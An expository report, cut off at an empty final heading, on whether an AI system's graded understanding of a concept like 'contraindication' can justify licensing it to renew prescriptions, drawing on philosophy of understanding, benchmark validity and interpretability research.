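# Can an AI system's understanding of a concept be graded well enough to license action?

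## The question and the parts of a graded license

In AI governance, a license to act is permission for an AI system to take a stated class of actions without a person approving each one first. Under a graded license, the system gets that permission once its measured understanding of a relevant concept is good enough. A concept here is a general notion with rules for what falls under it, rather than a single fact.

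The idea comes from how people treat one another. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that people ask whether a doctor or a pilot understands because they care about robust competence, which is hard to see. Robust competence is success at a task that lasts when conditions change. A patient knows little about a doctor's past work, most of which was routine. A few questions about why a treatment works, or what would change if the patient were older, take little time, and the answers often predict how the doctor will handle an odd case better than the track record does. It is far from settled whether the same shortcut works on a machine.

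A hypothetical clinic will let an AI system renew prescriptions on its own if the system understands the concept "contraindication" (a reason not to give a drug) well enough. A woman asks for three more months of propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure. Since her last renewal, another doctor has found that she has asthma, and propranolol can dangerously narrow the airways of people with asthma. The system should refuse and pass the request to a doctor. Somebody who understands the concept knows more than this one fact about propranolol and asthma. They also look for other reasons not to give a drug (such as pregnancy, a failing kidney, or a second drug that interacts with the first) and can tell a reason that rules a drug out from one that a doctor may weigh against the benefit. The example resembles a pilot of AI prescription renewal that Utah began in January 2026, which Perrone (2026)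 reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

Getting from "it understands contraindication" to a renewed prescription takes five links. The figures below are as invented as the clinic.

| Link | In the clinic's case | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A concept and a class of actions | "Contraindication"; renewals for adults from a list of 40 drugs | The act demands more than the concept covers, such as noticing that a record is two years old |
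| Evidence | Answers to 500 written cases | The cases resemble texts from the system's training, or leave out rare patients |
| A score | 94% right | The average hides one kind of case that the system always gets wrong |
| A pass mark: the score at or above which the clinic gives permission | 92% | Nobody worked out how much harm the remaining errors would do |
| A permission with limits | Renewals of up to 90 days; everything else goes to a doctor | The vendor updates the system, or the patients change, and the permission stays as it was |

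A score of 94% on 500 cases means 30 errors. These may be scattered across the set, or they may all be on the 30 patients in it who are pregnant. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025), a position paper, argues more generally that evaluators choose what a higher score means. They can report average performance or estimate mastery of each skill on a list, and the two results are not directly comparable. If all the errors were on pregnant patients, a skill-by-skill estimate would reveal the problem, but the system would still pass on its average score.

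### Whether, how well, and well enough

People often conflate three questions about an AI system: whether it understands anything at all, how well it understands a given concept, and whether it understands that concept well enough to license a given act.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that disputes over whether AI understands at all come less from the evidence than from differing criteria. Behaviorists count successful performance as understanding, functionalists require internal states that play the right causal roles, and others require grounding, a connection between symbols and the world through perception or action. In the Harvard news feature *Does AI understand?*, the philosopher Cheryl Chen takes a view of this last kind, that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Freeborn (2026), in *A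 Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, deliberately sets a lower bar, roughly an internal model that captures some regularities of its subject and yields adequate predictions from them.

The clinic's system fails Chen's standard before anyone has tested it, but it might soon pass a behaviorist's. No set of cases about contraindications would settle that disagreement, yet both sides could look at the same results and agree that the system mishandles pregnancy. The clinic can therefore continue its work without waiting for the philosophical dispute to end. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends a similar shift, from asking whether a system has a mind to asking which tasks it performs reliably. But if proponents of grounding are right, their theory may help predict where a system trained mostly on text will go wrong, and a tester who ignores it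 may not think to look there.

Whether a given grade of understanding is enough to license action also depends on the task and the information available to the system. Keyon Vafa, a researcher who appears in the same Harvard feature, and his colleagues trained a model on street directions around Manhattan. It gave accurate directions 99% of the time, but when the team reconstructed the map that its routes implied, they found invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonals through a right-angled grid. That poor grasp of Manhattan would be good enough for an ordinary trip, but a driver who had to find a way around closed streets would want an accurate map. Even a system with a perfect grasp of contraindication would renew the propranolol if it had no access to the record of the asthma.

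What follows concerns degree and sufficiency, and leaves open whether machines understand in Chen's sense.

### What the clinic would be licensing

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. A token may be a word or a fragment of a word. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, which update each token's numbers with information from the text before it. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier.

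The weights are the numbers inside the program that fix this arithmetic. They start out random, and training adjusts them over a very large body of text to improve the predictions. Developers then adjust them further with example instructions and human ratings of answers. After that, ordinary use does not change them. Internal activity consists of the numbers that the layers compute afresh for each input. A question about asthma and a question about haiku run through the same weights but produce different activity. Whatever a model has learned about contraindications is stored in its weights, and any use of that learning in a particular case has to show up in its activity.

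The program usually draws its next token from the computed probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. The same question can therefore get different answers, so one right answer is weak evidence of understanding.

A language model on its own produces text, while an agent acts, observes the result and adjusts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as a large language model (LLM) plus a harness, the code that assembles the model's input, calls outside tools and feeds the results back in. If a model writes a wrong sentence about propranolol and asthma, a doctor may read it and discard it. In an agent, the harness may treat the output as an instruction and send the prescription to the pharmacy. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists permissions as one part of an agent and notes that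 people can give a weak model broad credentials. The engineering does not ensure that an agent's permissions match its ability.

So the clinic would be licensing the model together with the way doctors use it, which can make a large difference to the results. Lin describes a 2024 randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone beat the conventional group by 16 points. In a follow-up using the same cases, doctor and model assessed each case separately before the model combined their views. Doctors then scored 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Lin advises evaluating the configuration that people will actually use.

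### From behavior to a hidden trait

Evaluators mostly test models with benchmarks, which are standardized sets of questions with known answers and a scoring rule. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) compares them to intelligence tests. In both, the tester records behavior, in the form of answers, to learn about a hidden trait, which psychologists call a construct. Competence can be seen in behavior, but understanding, if it explains why the competence lasts, is a hidden trait that the clinic can only infer.

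Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts from the theory of testing of what licenses an inference from a test score. On the causal account, the trait must exist inside the test-taker and cause the scores, so the clinic would need to find something in the network that functions as the concept. On the inferential account, the evidence need only support the particular conclusion someone draws from the score. Freiesleben prefers a third account, which places the trait in a web of expected relations. A system that grasps contraindication should also do well on drug interactions and on dosing for weak kidneys, and a high score without those results would be suspect. Freiesleben doubts that the causal account suits language models at present, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to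 possess a trait such as reasoning rather than show patterns of behavior that resemble it.

Queloz and Beckmann list the signs by which people recognize understanding: concise explanation from principles, accurate prediction, success on hard cases, sensible answers to "what if" questions, and errors that follow a pattern. They add that these signs work because they are difficult to fake consistently, "at least for human agents". That qualification is crucial for machines. A student who can explain why propranolol harms people with asthma has almost certainly understood something about airways, but a model trained on thousands of such explanations might produce one without whatever makes the student reliable. Evidence from inside the network could help, but van Duijn and colleagues find that most evidence about machine cognition is still behavioral.

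Even without hidden traits, it is risky to assume that a score on one set of questions will hold on another. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs, by following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking stayed the same. The stable ranking is reassuring for anyone choosing the best model, but the drop is bad news for a license, because a pass mark depends on the level of the score.

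### Joining the links

The clinic's chain can fail even if every link holds, as Reynolds (2026) shows in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Different people usually produce the pieces of evidence, and two sound studies support a joint conclusion only if the endpoint of one is the starting point of the next. Reynolds compares them on five counts: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. All five could differ in the clinic's case. The vendor tested a bare model last spring on tidy written cases and counted right answers, whereas the clinic will run an agent next winter on patchy records and cares about harm. Something similar has happened in law, where vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucination (invented or false content) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues (2025), whom Reynolds cites, then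 found that two of the tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

A subtler failure remains when all five counts match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether a renewal contains an error, and Z whether an error reaches the patient after a pharmacist has looked at the prescription. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

A study of pharmacists gives only P(Z | D), the chance that an error slips past them, averaged over systems. Using that average in the formula is safe if the benchmark score doesn't help predict whether pharmacists will catch an error, but it may well help. Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 renewals. The lower-scoring one makes 100 errors, mostly blatant, and pharmacists catch 95. The higher-scoring one makes 20, mostly omissions that leave no mark on the prescription, and pharmacists catch 10. Overall they catch 105 of 120, or 87.5%, so a clinic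 relying on the average would expect two or three of the higher-scoring system's errors to reach patients. In fact, ten would, compared with five from the lower-scoring system.

Reynolds points to a way around much of this by testing the final arrangement directly on a sample of the clinic's own requests and dropping the broad claim about ability. That is often the sounder course. The best reason to grade understanding at all is that a trial can miss rare cases. If a dangerous combination turns up once in 2,000 renewals, a trial of 1,000 has about a 60% chance of containing no example of it. Questions about the concept can cover cases that a trial misses, provided that good answers predict good conduct.

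### What models can do in late 2026

The literature on machine understanding reports many failures by systems that do a great deal well. Language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and now solve research-level problems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take people. By its original measure, the length of task that leading models can complete doubled every four months, and its November 2026 update found some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

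AI progress is strongest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Competence is also jagged, meaning strong on some tasks and weak on others that look similar or easier. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found models inconsistent on elementary questions that they could nearly always solve given several tries. Renewing a prescription involves some work that is easy to verify, such as checking a drug against a list of diagnoses, and some that takes judgment, such as deciding whether a vague note about "wheezing last winter" should stop a renewal.

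## What it means to understand something well enough for a task

Philosophers have proposed several ways to relate how well someone understands something to the task they need to do. They disagree about what degrees of understanding measure and who decides how much understanding is enough.

### Measuring down from complete understanding

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, argues that most accounts are wrong to start with the minimum a person needs in order to understand something and then treat better understanding as an improvement on it. The minimum tends to come out too high. For example, an account might say that understanding why something happens requires knowing a correct explanation of it. Galileo imagined a heavy weight tied to a light one and showed that a contradiction follows if heavier things fall faster. Someone who follows the argument learns that the acceleration of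 a falling body cannot depend on its mass, but not what it does depend on. That person seems to understand something new without having an explanation.

Kelp therefore starts by defining maximal understanding of a phenomenon as "fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge" of it. Comprehensive knowledge includes every truth about the phenomenon itself and about how it relates to other things. For the Earth, this includes its size, its composition and its path around the sun.

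The requirement that beliefs be connected comes from an example about litmus paper. A man knows four facts: a drop of some substance turned a piece of blue litmus paper red, acids and only acids do this, the substance is an acid, and the paper turned red because the substance is an acid. But he heard each fact from a different person in a different language and has not yet put them together, so he understands almost nothing about the event despite knowing a good deal about it. More facts, even facts about how the others are related, would not help if he learned them in the same disconnected way. He has to base his beliefs on one another, for example by believing that the substance is an acid on the ground that the paper turned red and only acids do that. A drug database could likewise hold every relevant fact about propranolol and asthma and still lack these connections.

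On Kelp's account, the closer someone comes to complete and fully connected knowledge of something, the better they understand it. Kelp mentions that completeness might correspond to breadth and connection to depth, but does not develop the idea or say how to calculate someone's distance from such knowledge.

An outright attribution, such as "she understands the geography of Scotland", then needs a threshold, which the context sets by fixing a task. The sentence is true if she is close enough to maximal understanding that she would be sufficiently likely to succeed at the task, provided she also had the other skills it requires and used them in favorable conditions. Primary school teachers going over an exam may truly say it of a pupil, while a committee hiring a professor of geography would have to deny it of the same pupil, even though her understanding is the same in both cases.

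In the clinic, "the system understands contraindication" could likewise be true when the task is to renew prescriptions for 40 familiar drugs and false when the task is to choose a new treatment. This is useful because it replaces a vague question with one about a specific task. Two parts of the definition still need care before anyone uses it to license action.

Kelp includes the proviso about skills for good reasons. A dyslexic student may understand a subject and fail every written test of it, and Kelp thinks an all-knowing being that never drew an inference would still understand everything. But a system that would handle renewals perfectly if it could read scanned letters also meets the condition, and nobody should let it renew prescriptions from scanned letters. In Kelp's sense, a system understands enough for a task if any failure at the task would be due to something other than a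 lack of understanding. The clinic has to check for other obstacles separately.

The other is the phrase "sufficiently likely", which Kelp does not quantify. A sensible number would depend on the consequences of mistakes, which whoever sets the pass mark would have to judge.

### Several dimensions, and whose context counts

Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, agrees that context sets the threshold but doubts that the same ideal applies in every context, and so sees no need for a fixed maximum. Baumberger grades understanding directly, along three dimensions that concern a person who understands a subject through a theory. "Theory" here includes models and historical narratives.

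- Grasp is the ability to use the theory. Two climate scientists may both be able to run the same climate model and read its output. If only one of them can tell roughly how the results would change with a different component, without running it again, that scientist understands the climate better.
- Fit with the facts is the theory's similarity to its subject in the respects that matter. A climate model that adds the carbon cycle gives a better understanding than one that leaves it out, other things being equal, even if its forecasts do not improve.
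- Justification is the quality of a person's reasons for relying on the theory. A scientist who can judge the model's accuracy for herself understands more than a colleague who takes it on trust.

Baumberger also requires the person to be sufficiently committed to the theory, which means being disposed to use it when a question calls for it. This condition does not count toward the grade, and commitment does not require belief. Climate scientists rely on models they know to be false in places, and Baumberger wants to count this as understanding.

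The commitment condition is surprisingly demanding when applied to the clinic. A system that could state the rule about asthma whenever a tester asked, but ignored it when renewing prescriptions, would fail the condition however good its explanations were.

The dimensions can also conflict. A more faithful climate model may be too complicated to use easily. Reliable regional projections justify the added complexity, but the simpler model is often better in a classroom. Baumberger doubts that any theory will let people calculate a grade mechanically, because the terms are open to interpretation and the weights depend on context. A reviewer of the paper objected that the account then can't settle who understands better when two people are each ahead on a different dimension. Baumberger replied that people can use their intuitive judgments about some cases to set the weights and hold back other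 cases to test them, much as modelers split a data set. A clinic could set and test its own weights in a similar way by asking pharmacists to compare pairs of systems.

The weights can decide the order. Morales Carbonell, in *Understanding Attribution*, illustrates this with a simple theory on which understanding has a scope s (how much someone grasps) and a firmness f (how firmly), both on a scale from 0 to 1. If r is the importance of scope, then the quality of the understanding is

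Q = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose one system knows something about nearly every contraindication (s = 0.9, f = 0.5), and another knows fewer but knows them well (s = 0.6, f = 0.8). If the weight on s is r = 0.7, the first system scores higher, 0.78 to 0.66. If r = 0.3, the second scores higher, 0.74 to 0.62. So a clinic needs to decide what it wants the understanding for before it asks a vendor which system understands contraindication better.

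On Kelp's and Baumberger's views, the same things count toward understanding in every context, and only the threshold or the weights change. Morales Carbonell holds that the task also determines what to measure. One task may require only accurate judgments, while another may require judgments that are accurate and also cohere. A defender of a single measure can reply that it covers everything and gives some items no weight. But that would require a complete list of everything that could ever matter, and people keep finding new ways to pursue knowledge. Morales Carbonell concedes that the two views are equivalent if the single measure takes the context as an input and picks the relevant items from it.

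Suppose the clinic wants its system to explain refusals to patients as well as issue renewals. It would then need a different test. Raising the pass mark on its 500 written cases from 92% to 97% would not be enough, because a system could get every case right and still leave a frightened patient with no idea why she cannot have her pills.

In *The Epistemology of Understanding*, Bachmann complains that both Kelp and Baumberger leave "context" ambiguous. In his example, Martin's daughter asks whether he understands the tides. He says yes and explains how the moon's gravity raises bulges of water. That evening a physicist friend brings up the sun's influence, the tides in the Earth's land masses and the slowing of its rotation, and Martin concludes that he doesn't understand the tides. Bachmann considers both statements correct, because Martin could solve his daughter's problems but not the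 physicist's.

For Bachmann, whether someone understands something depends on the context of the person attributing the understanding. "S understands why p" is true when S knows some facts about p and some of the dependencies among them, and can use that knowledge to correctly solve every problem the speaker considers relevant, in a way the speaker finds suitable. This fits ordinary conversation well, but it is a poor basis for a license, because a careless speaker could make the attribution true by thinking of very few problems. A clinic that had never considered asthma could truthfully say that its system understands contraindication, even though the woman with the inhaler would still get propranolol. For a license, the relevant problems have to be those that will actually come up in the work, whether or not the person who signs the form has thought of them.

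### Why not simply measure success?

A clinic manager might lose patience with questions about understanding, since patients need correct renewals and the clinic can count those. Some philosophers would agree. Queloz and Beckmann quote Robert Brandom, who holds that understanding just is practical mastery, so a student of mathematics should practice the moves until he has mastered them rather than wait for some inner light to go on. They also quote Philipp Koralus, who holds that competence is what matters in understanding and that people should focus on it from now on, in machines as well as in humans.

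Queloz and Beckmann reply that understanding is only one of several sources of robust competence. Achilles succeeded in battle mainly because of his strength, speed and reflexes, whereas Kepler's success in predicting the planets' movements rested almost entirely on his understanding of their orbits. They hold that to understand a domain is to have an internal model of how its parts depend on one another, and that the model is deeper the more accurate, compact and widely applicable it is.

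Queloz and Beckmann therefore treat the concept of understanding as a proxy, a quick way to find the robust competence that a track record may not reveal. They do not claim that understanding matters more than competence. They and Koralus want much the same thing from a doctor, but they disagree about whether looking for understanding is a wise way to find it.

The argument that a track record is too thin to establish competence is weaker for machines. Watching a doctor through 10,000 consultations takes years, but a program can get through 10,000 written cases in hours, so its record need not be thin. An evaluator could still mistake brittle competence for robust competence, because more cases of a familiar kind don't show how the program would handle an unfamiliar one.

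The usual signs of understanding may also mislead. Queloz and Beckmann think that human understanding tends toward short, statable principles partly because people have to display it to win trust and pass it on to students. Training for predictive accuracy alone creates no such pressure, so they expect it to produce what they call opaque understanding, in which a model predicts very well but is too complicated to convey. Such a system could be robustly competent but explain itself badly, and a clinic that graded only explanations would reject it. So the proxy argument supports testing machines for understanding, but not testing them only in the ways that work on people.

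### What people use the word for

If the concept of understanding helps people find someone to rely on, they should be more likely to say a person understands something when they are more willing to rely on that person. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015) had already tested a similar idea in *Depth and deference*, comparing "understands why" with "knows why" in four online experiments with American adults.

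In the opening experiment, 142 people read about a man named Richard. In one version, he has heard that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit but could not answer any follow-up questions. In another, he knows a lot about both Mercury and relativity but has never connected them. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, their agreement with either the statement that Richard knows why the orbit has its oddities or the statement that he understands why. When he had never made the connection, both ratings were low and did not differ significantly. When he had only heard that relativity explains the oddities, participants agreed significantly more that he knows why than that he understands why.

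The next experiment followed a student, Edward, through four days of learning why the dinosaurs died out. He started with no idea, then learned that an asteroid was responsible, then that its debris blocked the sunlight and stopped plants from growing normally, and finally the full explanation, including why other asteroids didn't do the same damage. The 99 participants rated either his knowledge or his understanding, and they gave higher ratings at every step. At each stage after the start, ratings of his knowledge were higher than ratings of his understanding.

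The remaining two experiments, with 65 and 47 participants, added deference. Everyone read eight stories about people who lean on a keyboard and make an "X" appear on the screen. The characters range from someone who knows almost nothing about computers to someone who knows more about them than anyone else, including the underlying physics. Participants rated how far each character knew and understood why the X appeared, and how useful the character would be for various purposes. For each participant, the researchers then calculated how closely the ratings moved together across the eight stories. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

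| Judgment about the character | Average correlation with "knows why" | Average correlation with "understands why" |
|---|---|---|
| Good source for a game-show question on how to make an X appear | 0.865 | 0.864 |
| Good source of help with a technical computer problem | 0.678 | 0.735 |
| Could solve a problem with the computer (last experiment) | 0.619 | 0.726 |
| Good person to consult about such a problem (last experiment) | 0.619 | 0.716 |

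Which word people had rated made no difference for the narrow fact, but "understands" was the better guide for new problems in the same field. When asked about help with a hard problem in economics, 34 of the 65 participants gave every character the same answer, so people were not simply treating the better-informed characters as more intelligent in general.

This fits the proxy argument, though the evidence is modest. The gaps in the table run from about 0.06 to 0.11, and we should expect high correlations when every rating rises with the same eight steps. Wilkenfeld and colleagues point out that a correlation does not show what the concept is for. In most of their experiments, they also excluded nearly as many people as they kept, or more (188 excluded and 142 kept in the first). Reasons included not finishing and getting a reading question wrong.

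The stories also told participants what each character could and could not explain, but a patient deciding whether to trust a chatbot has only its answers to go on. If people defer to apparent depth, they will defer to a system whose explanations sound deep, whether or not it can handle the next problem. The experiments show that people link understanding with reliance, but do not establish how well people would judge whether a machine understands something or whether to rely on it.

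### A table and an equation

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by cognitive scientists, a philosopher and a computer scientist, illustrates the dispute over understanding and competence in AI with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the measurements reflect the effect of air friction, which the formula ignores.

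One scientist says that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding because it scored higher. Another says that EQUATION does because it contains the relation between time and distance. They agree on every fact about the programs, but the first thinks, as behaviorists do, that success is understanding, while the second thinks it is only evidence of something inside the system. Chen and colleagues call these views ability-based and model-based, and add that ability-based accounts usually look for a broad ability that extends beyond the test.

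A little arithmetic shows when the clinic should care. Suppose that in use, a share u of the inputs are times missing from the table, and that LOOK-UP gets all of these wrong. Suppose also that LOOK-UP stays at 83% on the rest and that EQUATION stays at 76% throughout. Then EQUATION does better overall when

0.83 × (1 − u) < 0.76

which holds once u is greater than about 8.4%. Below that, the program with no grasp of gravity is the better tool. Chen and colleagues themselves allow that for AI systems that serve as tools, performance may be what matters most. If the clinic's task were to check 40 drugs against a fixed list of diagnoses, a well-kept table might be all it needed, and grading the table's understanding would be a waste of time.

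Koralus is right, then, about what the clinic should want, but, as in the proxy argument, a score on known cases may not reveal it. These points are compatible if the clinic treats a grade of understanding as a forecast about untested cases. Chen and colleagues use the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, to illustrate how a forecast that works for people may fail for machines. A law student's high score is good evidence of legal understanding because it usually comes with experience and an ability to handle new problems. GPT-4 scored high without the experience and perhaps without the ability.

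They advise spelling out S and T in each claim that "S understands T". S might be a bare model, a model with access to records, or a model together with the person who directs it. T might be all of medicine or the contraindications of 40 drugs. When the evidence is narrower than the claim, one should narrow the claim. They give the example of an AI psychiatrist with the power to prescribe drugs for anxiety. People could agree on all the test results and still disagree on whether to allow it, because they mean different things by "understanding". The paper also notes that philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief, and that whether AI systems have beliefs is controversial. This need not rule out an account like Kelp's, since one could replace beliefs with other internal representations that have similar content.

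### Knowledge, understanding and permission to act

Philosophers have thought harder about when knowledge entitles someone to act than about when understanding does. In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argue that when the best option depends on whether a proposition p is true, it is appropriate to treat p as a reason for acting if and only if one knows that p. For example, whether to renew a patient's propranolol depends on whether she has asthma. A doctor who knows she doesn't have it may treat that as a reason to renew, but a doctor who merely guesses so may not, even if the guess is right.

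Jessica Brown published the best-known counterexample in the same year. A surgeon sees a patient in the morning and decides to remove his diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient anesthetized on the table, she reads his notes before operating. A puzzled student asks a nurse whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. The nurse replies that of course she knows, but tells the student to think what would happen if she took out the wrong one. If the nurse is right, the surgeon knows that it is the left kidney and still should not operate on that knowledge alone.

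Defenders of the principle have several replies. Some deny that the surgeon knows, because knowing something takes more evidence when a mistake would be terrible. Stanley had argued for a view like this in an earlier book. It preserves the principle, but the nurse's remark sounds true, and it is odd for the surgeon to lose her knowledge on entering the operating room when her evidence hasn't changed. Others grant that she knows but add that, with so much at stake, she should also know that she knows. That is plausible, but it gives up the idea that plain knowledge is always enough. A third reply is that her knowledge is one reason among several, and hospital rules give her a separate reason to look at the notes. But if she may fully rely on its being the left kidney, she may also conclude that she will learn nothing new from the notes.

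All sides agree that she should check. For the clinic, this agreement matters more than which reply is right, because it means a system could know the relevant fact, by any ordinary standard, and still have good reason to look again or hand the case to a person.

Understanding cannot simply take over the role that Hawthorne and Stanley give to knowledge. A surgeon may understand kidneys very well and still not know which of a patient's two kidneys is diseased. Proper action also doesn't always require understanding. A new nurse who follows a sound checklist does nothing wrong, even if she couldn't explain half of the items.

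Their principle applies to one choice at a time, when the facts of the case are in, but a license covers future cases. A clinic that grants permission in January is deciding about patients who will write in June, so it can't yet ask whether the system knows that a particular woman has asthma. It can ask whether the system would look for asthma, recognize it as a reason to refuse, and notice that a record was too old to rely on. Those are questions about the system's understanding of contraindication. Similarly, the surgeon is careful to read the notes because she understands how operations go wrong and that removing a kidney is irreversible.

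A reasonable license would therefore require the system to understand the concept well enough, before it starts, for the range of cases the permission covers, and to know the facts on which each renewal depends. The clinic would also have to decide which renewals need a second look even when the system knows those facts.

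## Sorting understanding into levels of depth

A clinic that requires its system to understand contraindication well enough needs a way to grade that understanding. The obvious choice is a depth scheme, which orders understanding into levels from shallow to deep. People already use rough schemes of this kind, for example when they say that a student has memorized the facts but hasn't grasped the principle. A scheme used for licensing has to meet a higher standard, because the clinic must be able to tell from the grade what the system will and won't be able to do.

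### What a single grade assumes

A depth scheme can sum up a system in one grade only if it meets three conditions. All the levels have to measure the same thing, so that a higher level means more of it. The levels have to come in the same order for every system. And the scale has to be cumulative, so that a system that passes a higher level also passes every lower one. Otherwise a reader could not tell from a grade of "level 3" whether the system had passed levels 1 and 2.

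The social scientist Louis Guttman worked out how to test for this in the 1940s. The tester gives the same tasks to several people or systems, writes down who passed what, and looks for rows that break the pattern. These are invented results for five systems on four levels of understanding "contraindication":

| System | 1. Defines the term | 2. Recalls what rules out a drug | 3. Finds it in a patient's record | 4. Works out who should avoid an unfamiliar drug | Levels passed |
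|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| B | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| C | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| D | pass | fail | fail | fail | 1 |
| E | pass | fail | fail | pass | 2 |

Four levels allow 16 patterns of passes and failures, and only five fit a cumulative scale. Systems A to D fit, but E does not. C and E both passed two levels, so someone who sees only the totals will treat them as equals. But only C can recall that propranolol is dangerous for people with asthma, and E can reason about a drug that C can't.

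Guttman's summary figure, the coefficient of reproducibility, is the share of results that fit the scale. One way to count errors is to find the fewest results that would have to change for all of them to fit. Turning E's last pass into a failure would be enough, so there is one error in 20 results and the coefficient is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. By convention 0.90 is good enough, so the scheme passes, even though E, the system a clinic is about to license, doesn't fit the scale. Levels that every system passes also inflate the figure. Level 1 is one of these, so its column can't contain an error, and without it the coefficient falls to 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93. For a license, a system's own row matters more than the coefficient. The tester should also ask several questions at each level, since one failure may be a slip.

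Some formal accounts rule out a row like E's from the start. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei 2026) develops a logic for statements about how well someone understands why something is so. U_i^n φ means that agent i understands why φ at level n, and (i ≻ j)φ means that i understands why φ better than j does. Level 1 is minimal understanding, level 2 is everyday understanding, some higher level is typical of scientists, and ideal understanding requires every finite level. Each explanation in the logic has a grade, and one that is good enough for level 3 is automatically good enough for levels 1 and 2. When the number of levels is finite, anything the logic can express with "better than" can also be expressed without it.

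The assumption that reaching one level means having reached those below it is more reasonable for Wei's levels than for those in the table. Wei's levels are increasingly strict standards for answering one question, such as why the Earth orbits the Sun, and an answer that satisfies an astrophysics seminar would normally satisfy a schoolteacher too. The levels in the table are different tasks, so there is less reason to expect someone who manages one to manage another.

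Wei's logic also sensibly gives an either-or explanation a lower grade than the explanations it combines. For example, a system might be able to say that either asthma or a slow heartbeat rules out propranolol for this patient, but not which. The logic leaves open why one standard counts as stronger than another. A stronger standard might require explanations that are more specific, fit better with the rest of science, or still hold when circumstances change. Someone has to choose how to weigh these criteria, as with Baumberger's dimensions.

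### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three tiers of understanding, each defined by the different kind of organization it requires inside the network. The clinic examples are this report's additions.

| Tier | What the network needs | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature: a pattern of internal activity that responds to one thing under many descriptions and influences the output | "Propranolol", the brand name Inderal and a misspelling of either all activate the same feature |
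| State-of-the-world | Learned links between features, or a running picture that changes as events do | The network links propranolol to danger in asthma, and registers that a patient stopped one drug in March and started another in May |
| Principled | A circuit: a part of the network that computes the answers to a whole class of cases | The network works out from how propranolol acts on the airways that similar drugs are dangerous too |

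The evidence for the tiers comes from experiments on neural networks, including one that kept track of an Othello board and one that learned a general method for adding numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock.

Beckmann and Queloz call the tiers hierarchical, and it is hard to see how a network could have a principle about beta-blockers (the class of drugs that includes propranolol) without some representation of beta-blockers. Principles depend less strictly on stored facts. The network that learned clock arithmetic first memorized its examples, then lost them as it developed a general method that could regenerate every sum. But medicine has many facts that no simple principle will regenerate.

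A lower tier of understanding can be safer when a plausible principle has an exception that the system hasn't learned. Timolol eye drops, for example, treat glaucoma, but timolol is a beta-blocker, and enough of it can reach the lungs to set off an asthma attack. A system that reasons that a drug in the eye acts only on the eye might approve the drops for a patient with asthma, while one that had merely memorized a list of drugs to avoid in asthma would refuse.

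A model can also lose factual knowledge while largely keeping its general methods. Beckmann and Queloz describe work by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a supplied text. On a cumulative scale, a system shouldn't be able to lose the middle level and keep the top one.

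Even a well-established principle may not determine what a system does. Beckmann and Queloz describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from rote memory to general circuits, that run at the same time and jointly produce the answer. Researchers found a circuit in one model that correctly processed the form of a logical argument, but other mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could override it. The model was more reluctant to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than an equally valid one about apples being fruits. Similarly, even if the clinic's system has a sound circuit for contraindications, its response to a doctor's reassuring note in the record might override that circuit.

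Beckmann and Queloz argue that a few principles covering many cases are a good basis for trust, but they don't compare how systems on different tiers act, so their work doesn't directly show whether a higher tier predicts safer action. The comparison of LOOK-UP and EQUATION suggested that a principle is most valuable for cases that a list doesn't cover, such as a beta-blocker that has just come on the market.

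The tiers leave out a second kind of depth. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish crystallized understanding, a principle the network learned in training, from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle while working on a problem. A system could be strong in one and weak in the other.

### Depth as compression

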